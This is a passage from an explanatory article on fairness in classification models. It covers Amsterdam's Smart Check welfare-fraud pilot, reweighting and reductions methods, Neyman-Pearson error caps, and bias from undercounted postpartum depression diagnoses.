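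It isn't clear how good the comparison with caseworkers was. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applicants.

The city had weighted cases by nationality only, and its tests after the reweighting still found that the model wrongly flagged men more often than women. A few months later, the same model was wrongly flagging women more often than men. The weights cannot explain this reversal, because it happened after the city had applied them. Either the applicants had changed, the people judging the flags had changed, or the reversal was due to chance.

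Chance could plausibly explain the gap between women and men. Lighthouse Reports has published the full error tables on GitHub, but its written account gives the gap only as a percentage, with no margin of error. How likely chance is to produce such a gap depends heavily on the number of mistakes behind that percentage. Here is what a 22 percent gap would look like if the pilot had covered 800 women and 800 men.

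| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | Women wrongly flagged | Men wrongly flagged | Probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the true rates are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44 | 36 | 36% |
| 10% | 88 | 72 | 18% |
| 20% | 176 | 144 | 5% |

Caseworkers had flagged about 7 percent of people, and more than half of their investigations found nothing. Even if the model doubled the number of flags, it would have wrongly flagged about 8 percent of applicants, and chance alone could easily have produced the gap. The reversals in several groups are not independent evidence, because the groups consist of the same 1,600 people. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that Smart Check was biased against women, and better evidence that the city had not yet shown the model to be fair.

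Overcorrection may also explain why Dutch applicants, according to Lighthouse Reports, had substantially higher shares of wrongful flags. If the features completely revealed nationality, weights calculated from the base rates in the first table would cut a non-Dutch applicant's odds by 40 percent relative to a Dutch applicant's. Those base rates come from people caseworkers had picked out. If Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in general had problems at similar rates, that correction would be too large.

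The labels may also have contributed. A flag counted as wrong if city staff found nothing worth investigating, and the pilot's errors fell on the same two groups as the caseworkers' errors had. Staff who set a lower bar for non-Dutch applicants would produce this pattern whether the model or caseworkers did the screening. This is a guess, but the city could test it by having staff judge files without names or nationalities.

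### A threshold from another population

The rise in investigations has a simpler explanation. Suppose half the training cases were positive, 7 percent of ordinary applicants deserve an investigation, and the two populations do not otherwise differ. A score of 0.56 has odds of 1.27. Multiplying these by 0.075 to adjust for the lower base rate gives odds of about 0.095, or a probability of about 9 percent. If the true rate is closer to the council's 3 percent, the probability is about 4 percent.

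If the model's scores were true probabilities, a threshold of 0.56 would imply that a needless investigation is slightly worse than a missed case. But a score of 0.56 corresponds to a true probability of 9 percent, and a threshold of 9 percent implies that a missed case is about ten times as bad as a needless investigation. Philadelphia's officials chose that ratio for murder, but nobody in Amsterdam seems to have intended it. To investigate only people with a true probability above 56 percent, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 on the model's scale.

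This conversion assumes that people with nothing wrong look the same in both populations, which is unlikely, because caseworkers had selected the training cases for looking suspicious. At the opposite extreme, if caseworkers had judged applications only by the model's 15 features, the chance of a problem given those features would be the same among investigated people as among all applicants. The scores would then need no conversion, and fewer ordinary applicants would reach 0.56. In reality, caseworkers also read documents that were not part of the model's input, so the effective threshold was probably between 9 and 56 percent.

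Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and says the city could easily have raised it. That would have reduced the number of investigations, but the city would have had to measure the gaps between groups again, because the weights had balanced the wrongful flags at one threshold and in one set of applications. A higher threshold flags a different set of people, and the mix of nationalities among them may be quite different.

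### European law on sensitive data

To calculate the weights, the city needed to know the nationality of the people in the training data, even though the model didn't use it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, permits this if there is a legal basis and the data are necessary for a stated purpose. But under Article 9, an organisation may process special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health, only if an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

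Nationality, sex, age and parenthood are not special categories, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can fall under Article 9 if they indirectly reveal a listed characteristic. Sorting nationalities into Western and non-Western comes close to recording ethnic origin. The law protects people from misuse of such data, but it also makes it harder for developers to check for bias by ethnicity.

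Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, allows the provider of a high-risk system to process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. It must restrict access and reuse, keep the data from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, and a city that builds its own system is the provider. The permission would cover calculating weights by ethnicity, but not using ethnicity to decide whom to investigate.

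Smart Check ended before the Act existed. As passed, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on systems of this type. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to December 2027 at the latest, and extending the permission to use sensitive data to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. A developer should check which version is in force before relying on the permission.

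Data protection law also prevented the city from handing over individual records, so the reporters sent their tests to city staff, who ran them and returned error tables for eight demographic splits. This allowed far more checking than most agencies permit, but the reporters had to trust the city's results, and the city could not reproduce its original division of the data into training and test cases.

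### Was stopping the right decision?

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023 and later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a biased algorithm. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months. He admitted that the city could not say "definitely" that the model wasn't discriminating, and the pilot was too small to settle the question. If the model wrongly flagged a tenth of applicants, the pilot could measure the ratio between the wrongful-flag rates for women and men only to within about 30 percent either way. A full year at the same pace would have halved that margin, but it would also have put real applicants through the extra investigations, unless the city had first raised the threshold or gone back to re-examining flags without consequences.

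The advisory council had opposed the project from the start. It wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when so few applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that weights based on migration background could still leave migrant women worse off, or migrant women in particular postcodes, and that nobody would notice. This objection is hard to answer with a pilot of 1,600 people, which was too small even to settle the comparison between all women and all men. De Zwart would rather the city built an algorithm to find people who don't claim benefits they are entitled to.

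Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* presents the case as a test of responsible AI, a set of practices that includes bias audits, explainable models and consultation. The reporters say that Amsterdam followed all the advice and the system still failed, and they leave open whether better practice could have prevented this. Some of the failure looks avoidable. A developer could have predicted the threshold problem from the make-up of the training data, and the city could have trained and tested the model on a random sample of applications, as the tax researchers did with random audits. But the sample would have had to be large to contain enough positive cases, and the city would have had to investigate many people without any grounds for suspicion.

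In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter to the local audit office, the city's executive reasonably argued that a well-designed algorithm can be less biased than caseworkers, and that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, notes that by ending the pilot, the city chose to return to a process it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

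## Turning a fairness limit into costs the algorithm learns

Amsterdam's developers set their weights before training and found out only afterwards how much the groups' errors would differ. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which the user instead sets the largest acceptable gap, and an algorithm searches for costs that keep the model within it. The algorithm trains an ordinary weighted classifier, measures the gap in its predictions, changes the costs and trains again. Computer scientists call this a reduction because it solves a new problem by repeatedly using a tool built for an older one.

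### From a limit to a price

Write err(h) for the share of training cases that a classifier h gets wrong, r(h) for the share of all people it flags, and r_g(h) for the share it flags in group g. For demographic parity with a limit of ε, the problem is to

minimise err(h) subject to |r_g(h) − r(h)| ≤ ε for every group g.

A group's rate can be too high or too low, so each group has an upper and a lower limit, and two groups have four limits in all. The next step replaces the limits with prices. Each limit k gets a Lagrange multiplier λ_k, a number that is never negative, and the algorithm works with the sum

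L(h, λ) = err(h) + Σ λ_k × (v_k(h) − ε),

where v_k(h) is the group's distance from the overall rate in the direction that limit k restricts. Going over limit k by one percentage point now costs as much as raising the error rate by λ_k points.

Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game between two players. One chooses the classifier that makes L as small as possible. The other chooses the multipliers that make L as large as possible, which means raising the multiplier on any limit the classifier breaks. When neither player can do better by changing its own choice, the limits nearly hold, with some slack because the multipliers are capped, and the error rate is as low as the limits allow.

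Because L is a sum over people, the prices can be moved onto individual examples. Leaving someone unflagged still costs 1 if the person has the outcome and 0 otherwise. Flagging someone in group g costs

(1 if the person does not have the outcome, otherwise 0) + λ_g / p_g − Σ λ_a,

where p_g is the group's share of the data, λ_g is the multiplier on the group's upper limit minus the one on its lower limit, and the sum runs over all groups. In effect, each flag carries a surcharge in a group with too many flags and a discount in a group with too few.

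The same steps work for error rates and for any other average over a fixed set of people. They don't work for calibration or precision, because these are averages over the people who receive a given prediction, and that set changes with the classifier. The steps would therefore have worked for Amsterdam's measure, the number of wrongful flags divided by the number of people in the group, but not for the false discovery rate.

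### Two rounds by hand

The two hypothetical groups from the first section have 1,000 people each. In group A, 200 people have a score of 60 percent, and in group B, 400 do. Everyone else has a score of 10 percent. In this example, the limit is 2 percentage points and group membership is one of the inputs.

The algorithm keeps a running total θ_k for each limit, starting at zero, and calculates the multipliers from these totals:

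λ_k = M × exp(θ_k) / (1 + Σ exp(θ_j)).

M caps the sum of the multipliers. After each round, the algorithm adds η × (v_k − ε) to each total, where η is the step size. Here, M and η are both 2.

In round 1, all four multipliers are 0.4. Each group's two multipliers cancel out, so there is no surcharge, and the classifier flags everyone with a score of 60 percent. It flags 20 percent of A, 40 percent of B and 30 percent overall, so each group is 10 points from the overall rate. The totals for the two broken limits (B too high, A too low) rise to 2 × (0.10 − 0.02) = 0.16. The other two fall to 2 × (−0.10 − 0.02) = −0.24.

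In round 2, the multipliers are 0.477 on the broken limits and 0.320 on the others. They differ by 0.157, so the net multiplier is 0.157 for group B and −0.157 for group A. Each group is half the data, so flagging someone in B costs an extra 0.157 / 0.5, or 0.31, and flagging someone in A costs 0.31 less. An example's weight in training is the difference between the cost of flagging it and the cost of not flagging it.

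| | Cost of flagging | Cost of not flagging | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, has the outcome | −0.31 | 1 | 1.31 |
| Group A, does not have it | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Group B, has the outcome | 0.31 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Group B, does not have it | 1.31 | 0 | 1.31 |

These weights move the threshold to 34 percent for A and 66 percent for B. The new classifier still flags A's high scorers but nobody in B, so the gap is as large as before but in the opposite direction. The four totals all return to −0.08, and round 3 repeats round 1.

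A mixture of the two classifiers meets the limit, although neither does alone. The algorithm returns a randomised classifier, which picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each person and uses its decision. An equal mixture flags 20 percent of A and, on average, 20 percent of B, which is half of B's high scorers. Its error rate is 21 percent, compared with 19 percent for the first classifier and 23 percent for the second.

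This is stricter than the user asked for, since a limit of 2 points from the overall rate lets the groups differ by 4 points. With smaller steps and more rounds, the mixture would settle at 60 percent of the first classifier and 40 percent of the second. It would flag 24 percent of B, with an error rate of 20.6 percent. The surcharge would settle at 0.2, which puts B's threshold at exactly 60 percent, so flagging B's high scorers and not flagging them are equally good.

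At that point the multipliers on the two binding limits add up to 0.2, so tightening the limit by one point lowers accuracy by 0.2 points. Here an agency chooses the result it wants and then learns the error costs, whereas Philadelphia's officials chose the costs first and then had to find out how many people would be flagged.

For the same two groups, the Kamiran-Calders weights changed no decisions because they depend only on the recorded outcomes, whereas the reductions method sets its costs in response to the classifier's predictions. If the surcharge goes above 1, flagging costs more than not flagging even for someone who has the outcome, so the algorithm trains on that person as a negative. This is why Fairlearn, the open-source library that includes the method, describes it as both reweighting and relabelling the data.

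The finished model can also work without knowing anyone's group, but it may be less accurate. If the classifier in the example sees only the score, it has to treat all high scorers alike, so the most accurate way to meet the limit is to flag a random fifth of them in both groups. The two groups are then flagged at rates of 4 and 8 percent, the error rate is 23.8 percent, and each point of parity lowers accuracy by 0.6 points instead of 0.2. If a flag means a job interview, the employer meets the limit by turning away most of the promising candidates in both groups.

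### Tests on public data

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method in 2018 on four datasets: US census records (income by sex), Dutch census records (prestigious jobs by sex), reoffending records (by race), and law students' bar exam results (by race). They trained logistic regressions and boosted trees on three quarters of each dataset and measured error and disparity on the rest. The method matched or beat the alternatives in almost every case. Kamiran-Calders weights gave good accuracy for the disparity they achieved, but often left a substantial disparity. A method that adjusts a finished model's scores by group reduced disparity to about zero, sometimes with more errors. On most of the datasets, disparity could be greatly reduced with little loss of accuracy, but the Dutch records were the main exception.

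The method's guarantee assumes that every round of training finds the best possible classifier for the current weights, but real software only approximates this. The developer's choice of starting classifier matters a good deal. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) compares the method with a new one it proposes, using ten random splits of three datasets. The gap here is the difference between two groups' false negative rates, in percentage points.

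| | Income by sex: accuracy | Gap | Credit by sex: accuracy | Gap | Reoffending by race: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosting | 85.4% | 18.5 | 74.5% | 9.7 | 66.9% | 18.8 |
| Kamiran-Calders weights | 85.3% | 11.5 | 74.9% | 5.7 | 66.2% | 17.9 |
| Projected boosting, limit 0.25 | 81.1% | 4.3 | 73.3% | 4.6 | 66.9% | 18.8 |
| Projected boosting, limit 0.10 | 80.4% | 2.9 | 73.5% | 6.3 | 66.0% | 16.9 |
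| Reductions method | 76.1% | 0.0 | 70.0% | 0.0 | 58.6% | 5.0 |

The reductions method's perfect scores on income and credit look suspicious because a classifier that gives everyone the same prediction would produce the same results. The method's accuracy was identical across all ten splits of the data, at 76.1 percent for income and 70.0 percent for credit, which are the shares of the more common outcome in those datasets. The likely reason is that the experiment used trees with a single split, which give the algorithm very few distinct classifiers to combine. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform with a stronger classifier.

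Projected boosting limits the training weights instead of the predictions. In this kind of boosting, each new tree gives more weight to the cases earlier trees got wrong. Asiaee and Aryan change these weights as little as possible so that the total weight on positives differs between the groups by no more than the limit. They warn that this does not limit the difference in the model's predictions. On the reoffending data, for example, the ordinary weights already satisfied the limit of 0.25, so the method changed nothing and the gap in predictions stayed at 18.8 points. On the credit data, the tighter limit gave a slightly larger gap than the looser one, although that difference is well within the variation between splits.

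The reductions method is now easy to use. Fairlearn's version works with any learning method that accepts example weights, and IBM's AIF360 offers the same code under its own name. According to Fairlearn's *Reductions* guide, users can combine a fairness limit with a cost ratio and can also apply the limit separately within categories. An employer could require parity within each type of job, which would have changed almost nothing for the ten job applicants in the earlier example. The guide warns that past discrimination may have shaped the categories too.

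### What decides the loss of accuracy

The hand-worked example ended with one threshold for each group. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, prove that the best possible classifier under such a limit always has a similar form. For demographic parity, it flags a person with characteristics x when

p(x) > t + λ × (b(x) − s).

Here p(x) is the probability of the outcome for someone with characteristics x, b(x) is the probability that this person belongs to group B, and t is the threshold that the error costs imply. For a limit on the difference in rates, s is group B's share of the population. The multiplier λ can be negative if B is the group with too few flags.

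With t and s at 50 percent and λ at 0.2, the threshold is 60 percent for a known member of B and 40 percent for a known member of A, as in the example. If the model isn't given a person's group but their records suggest a 90 percent chance of belonging to B, the threshold is 58 percent. The same threshold applies to a member of A with such records.

The formula also suggests a simpler method. A developer can train one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the group, then combine them. The developer can then try different values of λ without retraining either model. In an experiment on German credit data, this method was generally competitive with an established one that builds the constraint into training.

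A limit reduces accuracy only by changing decisions. If the two errors have equal costs, changing the decision for someone with probability p adds |2p − 1| expected errors. In the example, the limit leaves 160 of B's high scorers unflagged, and each adds 0.2 expected errors. That makes 32 errors among 2,000 people, which accounts for the 1.6-point rise in the error rate. Parity therefore reduces accuracy least when it changes uncertain decisions, as in Kamiran and Calders's experiments.

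Menon and Williamson relate the loss of accuracy to how closely predicting the outcome aligns with predicting the group. The loss is largest when the same characteristics predict both, and zero if the unconstrained classifier already meets the limit. Each further tightening of a limit on the difference in rates reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before. They stress that the loss is inherent in the problem, so a better algorithm can't avoid it, though more informative data might reduce it.

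### Several protected attributes

Menon and Williamson consider one attribute with two values. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) extends the result to several attributes at once. The threshold shift becomes a weighted sum of the person's probabilities of belonging to each group. As before, each group has one fixed threshold if the model may use the attributes.

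The user still has to decide what counts as a group. If a model flags 30 percent of Dutch men, 10 percent of Dutch women, 10 percent of migrant men and 30 percent of migrant women, and the four groups are equal in size, the overall rate is 20 percent for men, women, Dutch people and migrants. The model would therefore meet separate limits on sex and nationality despite the differences between the four groups, a problem Hans de Zwart had warned Amsterdam about. A limit on each combination of sex and nationality would detect those differences, and would also keep the gaps by sex and by nationality within the same limit.

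Combining protected attributes is difficult because the number of groups multiplies. Two sexes, six ethnic groups and four age bands make 48 groups, some of them tiny. On census and reoffending data with up to two attributes, the 2025 methods usually gave better trade-offs than the reductions method, especially when the model could not use the protected attributes. But they need good estimates of the probability that each person belongs to each group, which are hard to get from small datasets.

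### Whether the limit holds for new people

All these limits apply to the training data, but the law covers the people the model will classify. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the extra violation on new data shrinks as the groups grow, typically in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size, so the smallest group is the main concern. If a model flags 20 percent of a sample of 100 people, the true rate could easily be 8 points higher or lower. Reducing that margin to 2 points takes a sample of about 1,500.

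A model that meets the fairness limit in training may miss it on new data, and searching for a model that meets the limit makes this problem worse, because some of the apparent success will be luck. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) ask whether a classifier with 80 percent parity in training will keep it in use, and answer "not quite". If the developer has aimed exactly at a legal benchmark such as four-fifths, even a small shortfall puts the classifier below it.

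One remedy is to split the data, fitting the classifier on one part and adjusting the multipliers on the other. The multipliers are much less likely to overfit than the classifier because there are only a few of them, while a neural network may have millions of parameters. In experiments, splitting the data made the limits hold better on new cases, but it leaves fewer cases for training. The developer may also want to set a limit somewhat tighter than the real requirement.

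Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on reoffending data, with sex as the protected attribute. Every method they tried was less fair on new cases than in training, particularly when there were few training cases. With some fairness methods, this difference was twice as large as with ordinary training. The researchers also derive an upper bound on the difference, which depends on the balance between the groups. By their formula, with everything else equal, the bound for groups of 950 and 50 people is about five times the bound for two groups of 500. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) similarly concludes that parity carries over to new cases only if the model has not adapted too closely to its sample and no group is too small.

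These results all assume that new cases come from the same population as the training data. Amsterdam's new cases did not, and no choice of multipliers would have corrected the mismatch.

### Decisions that depend on a draw

Fairlearn's *Mitigation* page warns that its models can give different outputs for identical data. In the hand-worked example, two people in group B with the same score of 60 percent could get different decisions, and either could get a different decision by applying again. An official could explain the score and the limit to the person who lost out, but the only reason the other person did better would be a random draw. An appeal body could not reproduce the decision unless the agency had recorded the draw.

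A lottery can be fair. If there are places for only half of a group of equally qualified people, many would prefer a draw to a tie-break on an irrelevant detail. But someone facing an investigation or refused a loan will probably expect a reason specific to their case.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest avoiding the draw by training classifiers at a range of multipliers and choosing one. That classifier may be less accurate or break the limit slightly. In the example, so many people share the same score that the only rules that meet the limit without a draw are to flag everyone or nobody. Real scores are usually much finer, so very few people will be exactly on the threshold, and Menon and Williamson's result implies that the best classifier needs a draw only for them. For most agencies, a fixed rule with a small recorded violation seems easier to defend than exact parity achieved by a draw,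 provided the law allows whatever use the rule makes of group membership.

### A hard cap on one error

Some requirements limit one kind of error instead of a gap between groups, such as a rule that a screening test may miss no more than 5 percent of cancers. Setting a cost ratio can't guarantee this, because the resulting false negative rate depends on the data. Neyman-Pearson classification caps the rate of the more serious error and minimizes the other.

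Choosing the threshold at which the error rate in the data is just under 5 percent does not ensure that the true error rate is below 5 percent. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tried this on 1,000 simulated datasets in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, and the true error rate was above 5 percent in about half of them, because an estimate is about as likely to be too low as too high.

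Their alternative keeps some cases out of training and uses them only to set the threshold. Suppose an agency wants to cap the false positive rate. It holds out n people without the outcome, calculates their scores, and flags only new people who score above the highest of them. No stricter threshold is available from these data. It fails if more than 5 percent of all people without the outcome would still score above it, which can happen only if all n held-out people came from the lower-scoring 95 percent. The probability of that is

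0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.95 = 0.95^n.

To be 95 percent confident of meeting the cap, the agency needs this probability to be 5 percent or less. It is 5.1 percent for 58 people and 4.8 percent for 59, so the agency needs at least 59 people. In general, n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α), where α is the cap and δ is the accepted risk of breaking it. The argument doesn't depend on how the model calculates its scores, so it works for a poor model as well as a good one, although a poor model will make many more errors of the other type.

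With only 59 held-out people, the guarantee requires setting the threshold at the highest of their scores. The average false positive rate is then 1.7 percent, far below the cap, and the model misses more cases as a result. With 1,000 held-out people, the agency can choose a threshold that 38 of their scores exceed, which raises the average rate to 3.9 percent.

A cap on missed cases works the same way, but the 59 held-out people must all have the outcome. At a base rate of 1 percent, an agency would need about 5,900 people to find that many, and more to train the model. Tong and colleagues apply the method to a record of state-led mass killings with only 60 positives among 6,365 observations. Holding out half of the positives gives 30 cases, too few to support a cap below about 9.5 percent with 95 percent confidence.

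*HNPclassifier* (2026), an R package, extends these caps to several ordered categories, such as grades of disease severity. A cap implies a cost ratio, even though it can sound more principled than one. If keeping misses below 5 percent requires a threshold of 2 percent, the agency is treating one miss as equal to 49 false alarms, and it should check whether it agrees with that ratio.

The guarantee also relies on correct labels. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) finds that mislabelled cases can make the original procedure too conservative. For example, if some held-out people recorded as healthy are really ill, their high scores push the threshold up. The false positive rate then stays well below its cap, but the model misses more ill people.

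## Postpartum depression: records that undercount one group

Missing cases do more harm when they are more common in one group, because a model trained on the records underestimates that group's risk. Models that predict postpartum depression, which affects about one in seven women who give birth in the United States, have this problem. The label is usually a diagnosis code or a prescription, so a woman with undiagnosed depression counts as healthy. Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, cite an estimate that doctors never identify nearly half of all mood and anxiety disorders around childbirth.

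### How a group comes to look healthier

A group's recorded rate is its true rate multiplied by the share of cases that reach the records. Suppose 15 percent of the women in each of two groups have postpartum depression, and doctors record 80 percent of the cases in one group and 40 percent in the other. The recorded rates are then 12 and 6 percent. A case can go unrecorded because the woman never sees a doctor, nobody asks about her mood, she doesn't answer openly, or nobody follows up on a worrying answer.

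Hall, Montoya and colleagues (2026), in *Racial differences in diagnosis of perinatal mood and anxiety disorders*, searched the insurance claims of 1,216 new mothers in Michigan for a diagnosis. All the women had reported symptoms in a survey and were covered by Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. After weighting the survey to represent the state, the researchers found a diagnosis for 44.5 percent of the White women and 27.2 percent of the Black women. The gap didn't narrow between 2016 and 2020, although by 2016 national bodies had recommended screening every patient.

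More screening may therefore not be enough. Ryckman, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Perinatal depression screening and diagnosis*, studied 79,992 deliveries in an Indiana health system that screened 90 percent of its patients. Black women had 23 percent higher odds of being screened than White women but 40 percent lower odds of a diagnosis. In Michigan, symptomatic Black women were about 0.6 times as likely to have a diagnosis as symptomatic White women. A similar shortfall in Indiana could explain most or all of the gap there, even if the two groups were equally healthy. The Indiana study didn't compare their screening scores, however, so it can't rule out that Black women had fewer symptoms.

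Recorded rates also change with insurance rules. Diagnoses rose when Medicaid coverage after birth expanded during the pandemic and fell when the expansion ended, according to Patient Care Online's *How Medicaid Policies Impact Postpartum Depression Care*.

### One formula, opposite corrections

Park, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models of Postpartum Depression*, trained models on the Medicaid claims of White and Black women. The data covered nearly 600,000 women, according to HealthExec's *IBM examines best methods to reduce bias around AI in healthcare*. The researchers compared three ways to reduce bias: deleting race from the inputs, Kamiran-Calders weights, and Prejudice Remover, which adds a penalty to the loss when predictions depend on race.

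The weights worked best, according to *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, a review of 12 studies by Huang, Galal and colleagues (2022). Without the weights, the model predicted postpartum depression for Black women at 0.31 times the rate for White women, and its false negative rate was 19 percentage points higher for Black women. With them, the ratio rose to 0.79, and the false negative rate was 2 points lower for Black women than for White women. In a second model, which predicted the use of mental health services, the ratio rose from 0.45 to 0.85 and the gap in false negative rates shrank from 11 points to 2.

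Huang and colleagues also report that Black women were in worse health than White women with the same predicted risk, as one would expect if the claims undercounted their illness. If so, the corrected model still predicts too little depression among Black women, because it flags them at about four fifths of the rate for White women. Its false negative rates also cover only women with a recorded diagnosis.

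Wong and colleagues instead changed the label, training models to predict the questionnaire results of 19,430 patients at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, which screens all its patients after a live birth. Here the difference was reversed, with patients from racial and ethnic minorities having 38 to 47 percent higher odds of a positive screen than non-Hispanic White patients, depending on the questionnaire. Without weights, the models predicted a positive screen 23.8 percentage points more often for minority patients than for non-Hispanic White patients, and the false negative rate was 18.4 percentage points lower for minority patients.

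The researchers then applied the Kamiran-Calders weights. The gap in positive predictions fell to 2.2 points, and minority patients' false negative rate was now 1.8 points higher than White patients'. By the usual fairness measures, this is also a success. But while the formula had raised the weight of Black women's recorded cases in the Medicaid data, in Los Angeles it raised the weight of White patients' cases. Wong and colleagues warn that weights like these can bring back bias against minority patients.

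But the original gap of 23.8 points was probably too wide. The models ranked patients poorly, with an AUC between 0.61 and 0.64, and the researchers had discarded negative cases from the training data to correct the class imbalance. Most scores must therefore have been close to 50 percent, where a small difference changes many decisions. For example, raising the odds by 40 percent moves a score from 46 to 54 percent.

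The questionnaires are imperfect labels too. Patients answered them within nine days of delivery, while postpartum depression can begin months later, and the hospital set low cutoffs to miss few cases. Wong and colleagues also cite studies in which low-income Black women reported milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses. Screening gave every patient a chance to be counted, but its results may still undercount some groups.

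### A weight for unrecorded cases

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) shows when a weight can correct this kind of undercount. Its model assumes that both groups have the same true base rate, that the records are correct for group A, and that each true case in group B is recorded as a negative with probability ν.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,600 women. In each group, 100 women have a history that gives them a 90 percent chance of depression, and the other 1,500 have a 10 percent chance. That makes 240 cases per group, or 15 percent. If half the cases in group B go unrecorded, its records show only 120. Among B's 100 high-risk women, 45 have a recorded diagnosis instead of 90, so a model trained on these records with a 50 percent threshold flags the high-risk women in A and nobody in B.

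Blum and Stangl multiply the weight of each recorded case in B by

Z = (1 − p(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − p)),

where p is the base rate in group A. With p at 15 percent and ν at 50 percent, Z is 0.925 / 0.425, or about 2.18. The 120 recorded cases then count as 261, against 1,480 recorded negatives, which is the same ratio as 240 to 1,360 in group A. A weight of 2 would be too small because the 120 missing cases are still among the negatives.

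With this weight, the model gives high-risk women in group B a score of 64 percent and flags them. The table shows the model's accuracy in group B.

| Model | Accuracy if the records are right | Accuracy if half the cases are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Without the weight (flags nobody in B) | 92.5% | 85% |
| With the weight (flags 100 women in B) | 91.9% | 90% |

A developer can normally calculate only the first column, and would conclude that the weight makes the model slightly worse. But if half the cases are missing from the records, the weight removes a third of the errors.

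In this example, Kamiran-Calders weights produce the same ratio of 2.18 between the groups, but they change the odds in both groups, multiplying them by 1.56 in group B and by 0.72 in group A. If A's records are accurate, the weights correct only part of the undercount in B and make A's scores too low.

### What the weight assumes

The most important assumption is that the groups have equal true base rates, since otherwise we can't infer from the gap in the records how many cases are missing. That assumption is far from certain here. *Racial Disparities in Postpartum Morbidity and Mortality*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 655 women in which the odds of early depressive symptoms were about twice as high for Black women as for White women. If the true rate is higher in the undercounted group, the weight is too small.

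The records for group A must also be correct. In Michigan, more than half of the White women with symptoms had no diagnosis either, so a weight that brings Black women up to the White rate would still leave both groups undercounted.

A third assumption is that cases go missing at random. If doctors mostly miss mild cases, the recorded cases are more severe on average, and no single weight can make up for the missing ones.

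The proof covers only decisions at a threshold of 50 percent, in a population where everyone has one of two levels of risk. The weighted scores are not reliable probabilities. In the example, a true risk of 10 percent becomes 10.3 percent, but 60 percent becomes 48 percent. If cases go missing at random, a developer who knows what share of them is recorded can do better than weighting by dividing the unweighted score by that share.

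The weight can also fail when healthy people are missing from the records. Blum and Stangl give an example in which a quarter of each group has the condition. In group B, 300 of 1,200 people have it, but only 150 of those 300 have a recorded diagnosis. If two thirds of the 900 healthy people are also missing from the data, 600 people remain, and the 150 recorded cases are again a quarter of the group. The formula therefore gives a weight of 1, although half the cases are mislabelled.

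For this situation, Blum and Stangl recommend equal opportunity, which requires the groups to have the same false negative rate. If cases go missing at random, the recorded ones are a fair sample of all cases, so the false negative rate calculated from the records is correct. In the example with 1,600 women, the weighted model misses 75 of B's 120 recorded cases and 150 of its 240 true cases, or 62.5 percent of each. Under this constraint, a model that flags nobody in B must also miss every case in A, which makes it too inaccurate. Blum and Stangl prove that the constraint recovers the best classifier whenever group B is no more than a third of the population and that classifier is wrong less than a quarter of the time. Equalized odds doesn't, because it also requires equal false positive rates, which mislabelled cases distort.

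### Learning the weights from the model's predictions

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, start from a different idea of how the bias arises. They imagine a person who tries to label accurately but is biased by some fixed amount, and they assume that the resulting labels are as close to the truth as that bias allows. From this they derive that

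true probability of label y ∝ recorded probability of y × exp(Σ λ_k c_k(x, y)),

where each c_k describes a fairness constraint that the true labels satisfy and λ_k measures how strongly the recorded labels depart from it. The exponential gives the weight for each example. With demographic parity and two groups, it multiplies everyone's odds in a group by the same amount.

Nobody knows the λ_k in advance, so the algorithm finds them by repeated training, much as the reductions method finds its costs. After each round, it raises the weight of positives in the group with too few positive predictions. Jiang and Nachum report that this produced fairer classifiers than standard methods on several public datasets, under several definitions of fairness. Those datasets generally lack a second, more reliable set of labels, so the results are better evidence that the method achieves parity than that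 it recovers the true labels.

The two theories describe different failures. If half of all depressed women in a group never see a doctor, the records miss obvious and doubtful cases equally, as Blum and Stangl assume. Jiang and Nachum's theory fits a doctor who sees every patient but needs more evidence to diagnose some of them. If this doctor divides the odds by 2.18, women with a 90 percent chance of depression still have a recorded rate of 81 percent, but women with a 10 percent chance have a recorded rate of only 5 percent. Both failures probably occur in postpartum care.

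### When the recorded difference is real

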